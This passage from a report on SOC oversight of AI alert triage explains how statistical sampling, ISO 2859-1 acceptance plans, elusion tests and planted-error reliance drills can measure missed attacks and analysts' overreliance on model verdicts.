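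Small teams have a similar problem. At Kohgadai's median of about 100 alerts a day, a SOC that auto-closed the same share of alerts would close 560 a week. At the invented SOC's error rate, it would have to check every auto-closed alert for nearly 11 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding a missed attack.

### What a clean sample rules out

A 5% sample in the invented SOC contains no errors 81% of the time. Such a result can still be used to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. If a share *p* of the closures are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is about (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When the checks find no errors, 3/*n* is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the error rate.

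For 400 clean checks, the limit is 3/400, or 0.75%. At that rate, the 8,000 closures would include 60 missed attacks, although the true number is four. If there were 60, the model would have labelled only 40 of 106 attacks malicious, a recall of 38% instead of 80%. A manager who reads "400 checked, no errors found" could easily think the model is far better than the audit has shown.

If 4,800 checks over twelve weeks found no missed attacks, the upper limit would fall to about 0.06%, or five missed attacks a week. The true rate would still be within that limit.

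Teams can also mislead themselves when they describe a sample by its margin of error. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of statistical claims in legal document review, points out that "±5% at a 95% confidence level" usually means a random sample of 385, and ±2% means about 2,400. The larger sample became so popular with lawyers that *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a "2399" method for deciding when to stop reviewing documents.

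Those margins assume the worst case, in which about half of the items have the property being measured. They are too wide to be useful for missed attacks, because two percentage points of 8,000 closures is 160 alerts, 40 times the number of missed attacks. If a sample of 2,399 closures contained no missed attacks, the rule of three would give a much tighter upper limit of about ten missed attacks among all 8,000. A SOC should therefore report the number of checks, the number of errors and the upper limit.

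### Checking risky closures more often

The team can find more errors with the same effort if it knows where they are likely to be. It might rank closures by the importance of the machine, the privileges of the account, or whether a second model's verdict differed.

Suppose three of the four missed attacks are among the 800 riskiest closures. The auditor checks 300 of those 800 and 100 of the other 7,200. The chance of missing all four attacks is (1 − 300/800)^3 × (1 − 100/7,200), or about 24%, so the same 400 checks have about a 76% chance of finding at least one.

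The gain depends on how accurate the ranking is. If it were no better than chance, each missed attack would still have a 5% chance on average of being in the sample, and the team's chance of sampling at least one of the four would return to 19%. If the ranking were misleading and all four attacks were among the "safe" 7,200, that chance would fall to about 5%. This could happen if the team ranked closures by the model's own confidence, because the model's most confident mistakes would rank among the safest closures.

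Risk-weighted sampling also distorts the estimated error rate unless the team corrects for the weighting. In this example, the auditor would find an average of 1.14 missed attacks a week. Treating the 400 checks as an ordinary 5% sample and multiplying by 20 would give an estimate of 23 missed attacks instead of four.

To correct for this, the auditor counts each error as one divided by the probability of drawing it. An error among the riskiest closures counts as 800/300, or 2.67 missed attacks, and an error among the rest counts as 7,200/100, or 72. Over many weeks, these estimates average four missed attacks. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, used samples with known selection probabilities in this way to compare document search methods.

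An estimate that is right on average can be far off in any one week. In the example, most weeks would give an estimate of zero, 2.67 or 5.33, and a rare week would give 72 or more. The table shows the estimate's standard deviation, which measures how much it varies around the true value of four.

| How the team divides 400 checks | Chance of finding at least one missed attack | Standard deviation of the estimate |
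|---|---|---|
| At random among all 8,000 | 19% | 8.7 |
| 300 among the riskiest 800, 100 among the rest | 76% | 8.7 |
| 200 among the riskiest 800, 200 among the rest | 59% | 6.6 |

The heavily weighted plan is four times as likely to find a missed attack, but it estimates the total no better than simple random sampling. An even split estimates the total somewhat better but finds attacks less often. A team therefore has to decide whether it mainly wants to find examples of the model's errors or measure how common they are.

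However the auditor divides the sample, it has to include some low-risk closures. If the team never samples a group, no weighting can correct for the errors in it. An attacker who learned what the model treats as routine could also hide malicious activity among those unsampled alerts.

### Acceptance sampling under ISO 2859-1

For decades, factories have checked large batches by inspecting samples, and some security companies now apply the same sampling rules to AI verdicts. The main standard is ISO 2859-1, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in January 2026. Its scope includes records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so applying it to closed alerts is reasonable.

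A team would apply it as follows:

1. Group the closures into lots, such as all the alerts that the model closed in a week.
2. Choose an acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst average defect rate that the team regards as tolerable.
3. Look up the sample size and the acceptance number, which is the largest number of defects the sample can contain if the lot is to pass.
4. Draw the sample at random, check it, and accept or reject the lot.
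5. Use the results to decide how strictly to inspect later lots.

*Acceptable Quality Limits*, a guide to the method by the security company Wirespeed, reproduces part of the tables. For a lot of 8,000 closures at the usual inspection level and an AQL of 2.5%, the team checks 200 and accepts the lot if it finds ten or fewer defects.

The fifth step is a set of switching rules, which SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises. Inspection starts at "normal" and becomes "tightened" if two lots fail within five consecutive lots. It returns to normal after five consecutive lots pass, but if five lots fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops because the process is too poor for sampling. After a long run of good results, inspection becomes "reduced" and uses smaller samples. The 2026 edition also lets a producer with a strong record skip inspection of some lots, according to ISO's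 *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026).

These rules matter because the AQL applies to the average over many lots. ANSI's introduction, *ISO 2859-1:2026*, wrongly describes the AQL as the most defects allowed in any one lot. Under the plan above, a lot with 5% defects, twice the AQL, would still pass about 58% of the time. Tighter inspection after repeated failures provides most of the customer's protection.

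ISO also intends the method for lots from one producer using one process. A SOC that changes its model, rewrites the instructions or adds a new type of alert has arguably started a new process, so a good record under the old process doesn't justify inspecting less.

### Sloppy reports and missed attacks

The plan works well for common, tolerable defects, such as a model's report that doesn't give an understandable reason for the verdict. The team checks 200 reports. In an acceptable week, when one report in 40 has this defect, the lot passes about 99% of the time. If one in ten has it, which would be a bad week, the lot fails about 99% of the time.

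The same plan is useless for detecting missed attacks. The lot contains four, and it fails only if the auditor finds 11, so it will always pass. An AQL of 2.5% allows an average of 200 missed attacks a week, but the SOC receives only 50 attacks a week in total.

The switching rules make the problem worse by allowing smaller samples. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that each lot that passes comfortably adds three points to a switching score, and a score of 30 allows reduced inspection. If missed attacks were the only defect the team counted, it could switch to smaller samples after ten weeks, even though the model had closed 40 attacks in that time.

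A stricter limit for serious defects can still be too loose. Microsoft's *Acceptance sampling*, documentation for its supply-chain software, gives an example with an AQL of 0.1% for critical defects, 0.65% for major ones and 2.5% for minor ones. 0.1% of 8,000 is eight missed attacks a week, twice the actual number. The lowest AQL listed in *Attribute Sampling Plans* is 0.010%, or slightly under one missed attack a week.

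Wirespeed's table has a column for an AQL of 0%, under which a single defect fails the lot. A missed attack should fail the lot, but a clean sample doesn't show that the error rate is 0%. With 200 checks, the invented SOC would pass about 90% of the time despite its four missed attacks. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 200 is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5%, or 120 missed attacks.

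Rejecting a weekly lot for a single defect doesn't prevent undeserved reduced inspection either. Under these strict plans, each pass adds two points to the switching score, so reduced inspection requires 15 weekly passes in a row. The invented SOC has about a 22% chance of getting them in its first 15 weeks.

*Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans* (Liuzza and Pap) describes a 1986 directive that removed AQLs (tolerable defect rates) from US defence specifications and allowed outright acceptance only when a sample contained no defects. A later Department of Defense standard (1996) encouraged suppliers to replace inspection with controls that prevent defects. The equivalent in a SOC would be to narrow the range of alerts the model may close by itself.

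A SOC also has to decide what to do when it rejects a lot. A factory can send a rejected lot back to the supplier or inspect every item in it. Re-examining all 8,000 closures would take 6,000 hours, or about 150 analysts working for a week. A more realistic response would be to recheck only the closures of the type that went wrong and stop the model from closing that type automatically until someone has fixed the problem.

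### Auditors who make mistakes, and blind checks

The calculations so far assume that an auditor who opens a missed attack will recognise it. If the auditor recognises only a share *s* of them, the formula becomes:

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f* × *s*)^*m*

In the disagreement review example, an independent analyst caught 80% of the attacks that the model had called benign, and an analyst influenced by the model's verdict caught 30%. The table applies the same rates to auditors checking 5% of the closures.

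| Share of missed attacks the auditor recognises | Chance of finding one in a week | Chance in twelve weeks | Upper limit after 400 clean checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19% | 91% | 60 missed attacks |
| 80% | 15% | 86% | 75 |
| 30% | 6% | 52% | 200 |

An auditor who trusts the model too much therefore records fewer of its errors, which makes the model look better. This bias weakens the audit as a safeguard against overreliance.

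Auditors can also mistake harmless closures for attacks. If they did so for one harmless closure in 100, they would report about four false finds a week, compared with one real find every five weeks. A second reviewer can check these reports with little effort because there are so few. But that reviewer won't see the attacks that the auditor passed as harmless, so the team needs another way to estimate *s*, such as planting known attacks in the sample.

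Professional experience doesn't guarantee consistent judgments. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues watched trained barristers review documents for a major case in the Irish courts. They noticed several odd patterns of behaviour that could have significantly affected the results if nobody had identified and controlled them.

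A blind check should raise *s*, but the queue itself can reveal the model's verdict, as it can in disagreement review. An auditor who sees only auto-closed alerts knows that the model called them all benign, and will soon learn that it was nearly always right.

The team could mix the 400 sampled alerts into the ordinary queue of 2,000, so the auditor can't tell which ones the model had closed. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for legal work, with blind judgments embedded in the normal review. In a SOC this works only with a judge-first workflow, because the sampled alerts would be the only ones without a verdict card in a verdict-first queue. A team that already uses judge-first could therefore blind its audit with little extra work.

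The auditor would also need to search the logs independently, since the model's evidence may lack the record that reveals the attack.

### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have long searched for rare items in large discard piles. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over all its documents relevant to the dispute. Software ranks or filters its files, people read the most promising ones, and the rest go unread. Reviewers check the unread files with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample and count the relevant documents.

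*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unread documents that are relevant. In a SOC, elusion would be the share of auto-closed alerts that are missed attacks.

Courts take elusion testing seriously. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case over neck-worn cooling fans in which the two sides disagreed about whether the plaintiff had handed over all its relevant emails. An order that the parties worked out with a court-appointed expert required the plaintiff to redo part of the work and carry out elusion testing.

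A sampling audit of auto-closed alerts is almost the same test. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, an article from ACEDS, an association of legal-technology specialists, explains why reviewers often sample the discard pile instead of the whole collection. When relevant documents are rare, a sample of the whole collection contains too few of them to estimate recall. In the invented SOC, 400 alerts drawn from all 10,000 would contain about two attacks.

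Elusion, like overall accuracy, can look excellent when recall is terrible. The invented SOC's auto-closed alerts have an elusion of 0.05%, but a program that closed every alert would have an elusion of only 0.5%.

We can estimate recall from elusion, but the estimate is unreliable with so few missed attacks. If we count every attack that reaches analysts as found, actual recall is 46 out of 50, or 92%. If the auditor finds no missed attacks in a 5% sample, the estimate is 100%. If the auditor finds one, it counts as 20 because the sample covers one in 20 alerts, and the estimate drops to 46 out of 66, or 70%.

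ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents that people have read as well as the discard pile, because testing only the discard pile can also make recall look too high. The pile in the cooling-fan case included emails that reviewers had read and rejected. For a SOC, this means also auditing the alerts that analysts closed. If the invented SOC's analysts followed every benign verdict, their 1,760 closures would contain six missed attacks. Checking 400 of those closures would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one missed attack, compared with 19% for checking 400 auto-closed alerts.

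Lewis and colleagues also warn against estimating recall after each batch of documents and stopping the first time the estimate reaches the target, as reviewers often do. Reviewers then tend to stop when the estimate is too high by chance, so true recall falls short of the target on average. In a simple example with a target of 50% and ten relevant documents in the sample, true recall averages about 45%.

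A SOC makes a similar mistake if it responds to a bad audit by drawing another sample from the same week. In the invented SOC, a 5% sample passes 81% of the time, but a team that draws a second sample after a failure passes about 97% of the time. To avoid this, the team should set the sample size beforehand and count every result.

The comparison has limits because a relevant email stays in the pile until someone reads it, while an intruder whose alert the model closed on Monday may have copied the company's files by Friday. An audit that takes twelve weeks to find a problem can improve the model, but it may come too late to stop the attacks it uncovers.

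### From measuring the model to changing reliance

An audit measures how often the model closes alerts about real attacks. That can help the team decide which alerts to automate, but it improves calibration only if analysts learn the results and use them to decide when to trust the model's verdicts and when to check them.

Analysts won't learn much from doing the audits themselves. If 38 analysts shared the 400 weekly checks equally, each would find a missed attack about once every three and a half years, so the team would have to pool the results and report them.

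Those reports could easily lead analysts to rely on the model too much. In four weeks out of five, analysts in the invented SOC would hear that the audit found no errors. The audit also covers only auto-closed alerts, of which one in 2,000 is a missed attack, compared with one in 293 of the alerts that reach analysts with a benign verdict. An analyst who applied the audit's error rate to their own queue would underestimate the risk almost sevenfold. A more useful report would give separate figures for the alerts that analysts see and describe the kinds of attack that the model had missed.

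Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, argues that sampling lets a team measure, and therefore calibrate, its trust in AI. The article, published by a security company that audits its own AI analyses, describes rules under which an organisation inspects the model more closely when quality falls and less closely when quality stays high. It gives no data on whether individual analysts accept fewer wrong verdicts as a result.

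Carragher and Hancock's face-matching work is indirect evidence that people respond to a system's track record. But its participants saw the system's answer on every trial, which is very different from reading a weekly summary of alerts that someone else checked. Greater reliance on a more accurate system also doesn't mean that people can tell which of its answers are wrong.

A SOC could test the effect of audit reports by giving them to a random half of its analysts and comparing how often the two groups accept wrong verdicts and reject right ones.

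## What agreement rates and planted errors reveal about an analyst

To run that trial, a SOC would need to measure how each analyst responds to the model's verdicts. It can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether an analyst relies on the model too much or too little.

### Four analysts and their agreement rates

The table shows how four analysts would score if each handled all 2,000 alerts that reach analysts in the invented SOC. The model there wrongly calls 200 harmless alerts malicious and six attacks benign. The independent analyst, from the disagreement review example, catches 80% of attacks and clears 95% of harmless alerts.

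| Analyst | Agreement rate | Follow-when-wrong rate | Wrong benign verdicts followed | Attacks missed, of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every verdict | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Is always right | 89.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Judges independently | 85.5% | 5.4% | 20% | 9.2 |
| Calls every alert benign | 88.0% | 2.9% | 100% | 46 |

A manager could find the first analyst by looking for very high agreement. But the agreement rates of the perfect analyst and the one who misses every attack differ by less than two points. Managers also have no fixed rate to aim for, because a perfect analyst's agreement rate equals the model's accuracy and changes whenever the model does.

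The follow-when-wrong rate separates the first three analysts, but it makes the fourth look excellent. That analyst calls everything benign and so rejects all 200 false alarms, which make up 97% of the wrong verdicts. A SOC therefore needs a separate rate for wrong benign verdicts. It also needs to measure how often the analyst rejects correct malicious verdicts, because those rejections account for 40 of the fourth analyst's 46 missed attacks.

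The independent analyst misses more attacks than the one who accepts everything because the model catches 87% of the attacks in this queue and the analyst catches only 80%. But the independent analyst also escalates fewer harmless alerts, about 98 instead of 200. Independence helps measure the model's influence, but it doesn't necessarily make an analyst better.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out how agreement relates to accuracy when there are two possible answers. Their definitions imply that:

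Final accuracy = model's accuracy + right overrides − wrong overrides

An analyst with a 90% agreement rate overrides 10% of all verdicts, or 200 of the 2,000. With that same agreement rate, the analyst's accuracy would be 99.7% if all 200 overridden verdicts were wrong, but 79.7% if all 200 were right.

Accuracy can be just as ambiguous. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that two workflow changes can seem equally effective even though one makes people override the AI more often and the other less often.

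### Measures based on a first judgment

When an analyst agrees with a correct AI verdict, we can't tell whether the model persuaded the analyst or the analyst reached the same conclusion independently. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by recording the person's answer before and after they see the AI's advice. The simplest measure is then the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, but a high rate could mean either good judgment or deference.

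Schemmer and colleagues therefore propose two measures. Both exclude cases where a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, because nobody can observe whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

- Relative AI reliance: of the wrong first answers that right advice contradicted, the share that the person changed to match it.
- Relative self-reliance: of the right first answers that wrong advice contradicted, the share that the person kept.

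In the face-matching experiment, for example, relative AI reliance was 59% and relative self-reliance was 84%. Someone who always switched to the AI's answer would score 100% and 0%, and someone who never switched would score the reverse.

Reporting only one of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can make a change look like an improvement when people have just become easier to persuade. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed important features. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation, by 1.0% to 24.6% (95% confidence interval).

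A combined score can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without them. That difference was not statistically significant, and there was no evidence in the experiment that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

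For a SOC, the main weakness of the paired measures is that they omit errors the analyst and the model share, such as the one attack a week that both the independent analyst and the model label benign. A team should count these errors separately.

Researchers have not settled on a standard either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, finds limited work on whether the measures are valid across fields.

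### Relying at the wrong rate and on the wrong alerts

An analyst can follow the model the right number of times but on the wrong alerts. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates this problem from relying on the AI too often or too rarely.

A person's reliance level is the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the evidence, and chooses the answer with the better expected result. This decision-maker can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

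Suppose an analyst and a model differ on 100 alerts. The model is right on 30, the analyst's first verdict is right on 70, and the evidence is good enough to tell who is right on each alert. The ideal decision-maker would follow the model on those 30 alerts and get all 100 right.

| How the analyst makes the final decision | Times the analyst follows the model | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
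|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model on the right 30 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the model on 30 chosen at random | 30 | 58 | 0 | 42 |
| Follows the model on 10, all correctly | 10 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Reliance loss is what an ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the model as often as this analyst does. Discrimination loss is the analyst's additional loss from choosing the wrong alerts to follow it on. Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the most anyone could gain from combining the two sets of answers, compared with always using the better one. In this example, always keeping the first verdict gets 70 right, so the maximum gain is 30.

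The two losses need different remedies. An analyst who rarely follows the model may need to learn how accurate it is, while one who follows it on the wrong alerts needs to know what kinds of mistakes it makes, such as marking any login from a familiar address as safe. Telling the second analyst to agree less often could make things worse. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a remedy for one loss will probably also affect the other.

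Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did rely on it slightly too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

They also reanalysed the earlier experiment led by Fogliato. Online participants had predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and the order of judging had made no clear difference. In the reanalysis, people who judged first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Judging first may therefore bring people closer to the right overall level of reliance without helping them recognise which predictions are wrong.

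This framework requires the most from a SOC. The team needs a first judgment and the correct answer for each alert, and a scoring rule that sets how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. It also has to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker could have done with the same evidence. If almost every alert is unique, that estimate can be too high, because a calculation can fit the known answers perfectly without capturing a pattern that holds for new alerts.

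### Hiding the verdict on a random share of alerts

A team can collect analysts' own verdicts without making judge-first its daily workflow. On a random 5% of alerts, the software hides the model's verdict until the analyst records one, then shows it before the analyst closes or escalates the alert. In the invented SOC, this would cover 100 alerts a week and take 75 hours if each alert took 45 minutes to investigate.

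The team can use these alerts in two ways:

- Compare first verdicts on the hidden alerts with final verdicts on the rest. Because the software chooses at random, the two groups should contain similar alerts, and any difference in agreement beyond chance comes from showing the verdict.
- Compare each first verdict on a hidden alert with the final one. This gives the switch rate and, once the team knows the correct answers, the paired measures.

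Suppose an analyst agrees with the model on 85% of alerts when its verdict is hidden and 97% when it is shown. Seeing the verdict raises agreement by 12 percentage points. The team can calculate this without knowing which verdicts were right, but it needs the correct answers to learn whether the influence helps or harms.

If ten analysts shared the queue equally, each would get ten hidden alerts a week, or 120 in twelve weeks. An unaided agreement rate of 85% would then have a margin of error of about six points, which is small enough to detect a 12-point influence but not a three-point one.

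The switch rate may not describe the analyst's usual behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a first answer can anchor the second, so people may accept less advice on hidden alerts than in an ordinary verdict-first queue. The comparison between hidden and visible alerts avoids this problem because it uses only the analyst's first verdict on each hidden alert. It still depends on the analyst working equally hard on both kinds of alert. An analyst who notices that the AI's verdict is missing may investigate more carefully than they would in a workflow without AI.

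Revealing the AI's verdict before an alert is closed matters for safety, because about two of the week's 40 correct malicious verdicts would be among those hidden from the analyst. An analyst working independently would dismiss one in five of those attacks.

### Too few errors to score one analyst

Randomly hiding the model's verdicts can measure how much the model influences an analyst overall, but it provides little evidence about missed attacks, because the 5% sample would contain only about one of the model's wrong benign verdicts every three weeks across the whole team.

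The full queue contains only six of these attacks a week, or about 2.6 a month for each of ten analysts, and the team will not discover all of them. A monthly ranking of analysts by the attacks they caught would mostly reflect luck. If ten equally good analysts each saw three of these attacks and had an 80% chance of catching each one, there would be a 67% chance that at least one analyst missed two or more.

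Planting errors provides more cases, but even 20 planted errors give an imprecise score. An analyst who catches 16 of 20 has a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. The team would need roughly 290 planted errors per analyst to distinguish reliably between one who catches 80% and one who catches 70%.

If ten similar analysts caught 160 of 200 planted errors between them, pooling their results would narrow the interval to about 74% to 85%. The team could use that figure to compare workflows.

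A few planted errors can expose an analyst who never checks the AI's benign verdicts. An analyst who catches 80% of planted errors has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing five out of five, so five misses are good evidence of a problem. The misses don't show whether the cause is overreliance, poor training or a badly designed test.

### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting errors in an AI's advice as a regular check. It compares this to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails to see who recognises them. The organisation can alter the advice by hand or instruct the model to give a convincing wrong answer.

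The proposal has five steps, which a SOC could apply as follows:

1. Decide how to impair the AI. The team might attach a benign verdict and a plausible explanation to a simulated attack. The mistake should be serious but not obvious.
2. Assess the risks. The team decides whether to run the drill in the live queue or a training environment, and who can stop it.
3. Run the drill without announcing the exact time.
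4. Check for harm. The team reverses any real consequences, tells the analyst what happened and watches for effects on morale or later decisions.
5. Correct overreliance, starting with a simple warning and moving to training if the problem continues.

Hunter and colleagues call a person overreliant only when they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. The analyst who caught 16 of 20 planted errors may not be overreliant in this sense, because the independent analyst also misses one attack in five. The team could test this by giving some analysts simulated attacks with the wrong verdict and others the same attacks with no verdict, then comparing the miss rates.

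A drill in the live queue has to look real without putting the company at risk. Changing the AI's verdict on a real attack would be dangerous unless another responder was already handling it. Replaying an old attack is safer, but an analyst who searches the current logs may find no trace of it. The drill would then penalise a careful analyst for closing the alert with good reason. Simulating the attack on a dedicated machine would be better, because the logs would contain real evidence.

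Hunter and colleagues suggest that some users should be able to suspend drills in an emergency, which in a SOC would most obviously mean a live incident. They also argue that some settings, such as nuclear command and control, are too dangerous for live drills. A training environment avoids these risks, but analysts who know they are in one may check more carefully than usual.

It is also hard to decide how often to run drills. In a medical example, Hunter and colleagues suggest altering one email in every thousand. At that rate the invented SOC would run two drills a week, and ten analysts would need about 100 weeks to face 20 each. Giving every analyst 20 a month would raise the number of wrong benign verdicts in the queue from six a week to about 52. Analysts would then meet these errors almost nine times as often, so their performance might no longer show how they behave when errors are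 rare.

Frequent drills could also cause underreliance. An analyst who has accepted a false benign verdict may start to reject correct malicious ones too. The debriefing should therefore describe what the model does well and explain the specific error, instead of just telling the analyst to be more sceptical.

Hunter and colleagues outline a trial that could detect whether drills make people too sceptical, though they don't report having run it. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two drills and feedback. If the drill group accepted fewer wrong answers but scored worse overall than the group with AI alone, the drills would have made people too sceptical. An optional fourth group would get the drills' altered questions without feedback, to show whether the feedback made the difference. A SOC could run the same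 trial with analysts, provided it measured the effect on later alerts as well as on the drills.

### What planted errors have shown so far

Researchers have planted errors in automation experiments for decades, usually to study overreliance rather than to reduce it. In a NASA-funded study that Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 undergraduates carried out simulated flight tasks, and half of the students had an automated aid. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always right.

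The aid gave six wrong instructions during the session, and participants followed 3.92 of them on average. Only one participant followed none, while 23.1% followed all six. The aid also failed to announce six of the 100 events. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for people without it.

Participants underestimated the aid. They estimated that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. They followed its mistakes even though they expected more of them than it made, so telling analysts the model's error rate may not be enough to make them check its output. The aid still helped overall. People who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

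These participants were students doing several tasks at once, including steering, which required constant attention. A SOC analyst may have more time to think about each alert. Still, the study shows that planted errors can reveal large differences between people that don't show up in an overall score.

There is also some evidence that experiencing errors changes later behaviour. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in industrial process control in which people encountered the system's errors during training and relied on it less afterwards. This supports the idea behind drills, but relying less helps only if people still accept correct advice.

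### Whether accountability makes people check

Analysts who know that their team measures reliance may check more carefully, even if they never fail a drill. Kupfer and colleagues report that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found, in a flight simulation, that making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias.

By contrast, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but this emerged only in an analysis after the experiment. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, in which case making someone else feel accountable would not have the same effect.

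Kupfer and colleagues tested accountability with an AI system for choosing job applicants. In each of two tasks, the 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, used a dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants. The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title.

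Participants received one of three instructions. The control group learned only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all relevant information. A third read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards.

| | Control | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
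|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right applicants chosen, first task | 4.10 of 5 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions | 3.72 of 5 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The responsibility notice had no significant effect on checking or on the choices, although people who received it reported feeling more responsible. The error warning increased some kinds of checking, but people who received it did not choose significantly better applicants, and they rated their decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs. A SOC that relied on warnings could therefore end up with more confident analysts who make no fewer mistakes.

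The experiment was not a strong test of whether people catch errors. On average, all groups chose more than four of the five right applicants, which left little room for improvement. Participants in all groups may also have expected the researchers to evaluate them, which could have made the control group feel accountable too. The notice was a single paragraph, and nobody actually had to justify their choices, whereas an analyst might discuss real cases with a supervisor every month.

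In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) studied accountability among 40 people who worked on a task with an AI. As the title indicates, their main result is about resource sharing, so it doesn't show whether accountable people catch more wrong verdicts.

What people are accountable for may matter more than whether they are monitored. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which performance improved when people were accountable for how they reached a decision, but not when they were accountable for the outcome. In a SOC, a supervisor could ask which log would have contradicted the model's verdict and whether the analyst looked at it. Asking why the agreement rate rose last month would give the analyst little to improve except the rate itself.

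### Gaming the measures

Any of these numbers can become a target. Suppose a manager decides that 90% is a healthy agreement rate. An analyst who used to accept everything could reach it by overriding one verdict in ten at random. On average, this would catch 0.6 of the six attacks the model called benign and dismiss four of the 40 it called malicious. The analyst would meet the target, but missed attacks would rise from six to 9.4 a week.

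Drills are harder to game than agreement rates, but analysts can still game them. An analyst scored only on catching planted attacks can pass every time by escalating everything. Colleagues can also warn each other about a drill or learn to recognise the style of the planted explanations. Measuring unnecessary escalations alongside missed attacks removes the reward for escalating everything, and varying the attacks makes drills harder to spot.

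A team can also avoid the incentive by using the numbers to examine the model instead of the analyst. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025) proposes that analysts record a short reason code whenever they override the model. A sudden rise in overrides could then point to missing data or a model that no longer fits the company's systems. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Reason codes would not cover the verdicts that analysts accept without checking, so a team would still need drills or hidden verdicts to detect overreliance.

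### Objections to watching analysts

Analysts may object that drills make their employer someone who tries to trick them. Hunter and colleagues warn that people could become anxious if they might be deceived at any moment. They also warn that users may avoid the drills by turning to AI systems that the organisation doesn't monitor. In a SOC, analysts might paste confidential logs into a public chatbot, which would itself be a security problem.

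They recommend debriefings and mild first responses, and say that if many people fail, the organisation should consider changing the system or the workflow instead of blaming individuals. These measures might make drills more acceptable, but a debriefing probably won't reassure an analyst who expects a bad score to affect their pay.

Analysts have a stronger, statistical objection to individual scores. With 20 planted errors, a manager can't reliably tell a good analyst from a mediocre one, so using the score for pay or promotion would be unfair even if everyone accepted the monitoring. A SOC could show analysts their own results and give managers only the pooled figures, though pooling would hide very little in a team of three.

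Pooling could also protect an analyst who approves every benign verdict without reviewing it. A reasonable exception would be to tell a supervisor when an analyst misses five planted attacks in a row, and to check the drills for faults before speaking to the analyst.

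## How security companies say they audit AI and analyst decisions

Several security companies audit samples of the decisions made by their analysts or their AI, and some have published their methods. Almost all of these accounts describe the company's own product or service, often on a page that also invites readers to book a demonstration. They are good evidence of what a team can run day to day, but much weaker evidence that the audits work.

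### Expel's daily check on human analysts

Peters and Hencinski (2021), in *How to measure SOC quality*, describe how their company, Expel, checks its human analysts. Expel monitors other companies' systems for a fee. On a typical day, software reduces millions of events to about 500 alerts. Analysts investigate about 33 of them further and find two or three incidents.

Each day a program draws 20 of the 500 alerts at random, along with five investigations and three incidents, from both the day and night shifts. An inspector reviews each one with a check sheet, which covers points such as whether the analyst took the right action. The inspector corrects and records any defects, and the day fails if there are too many.

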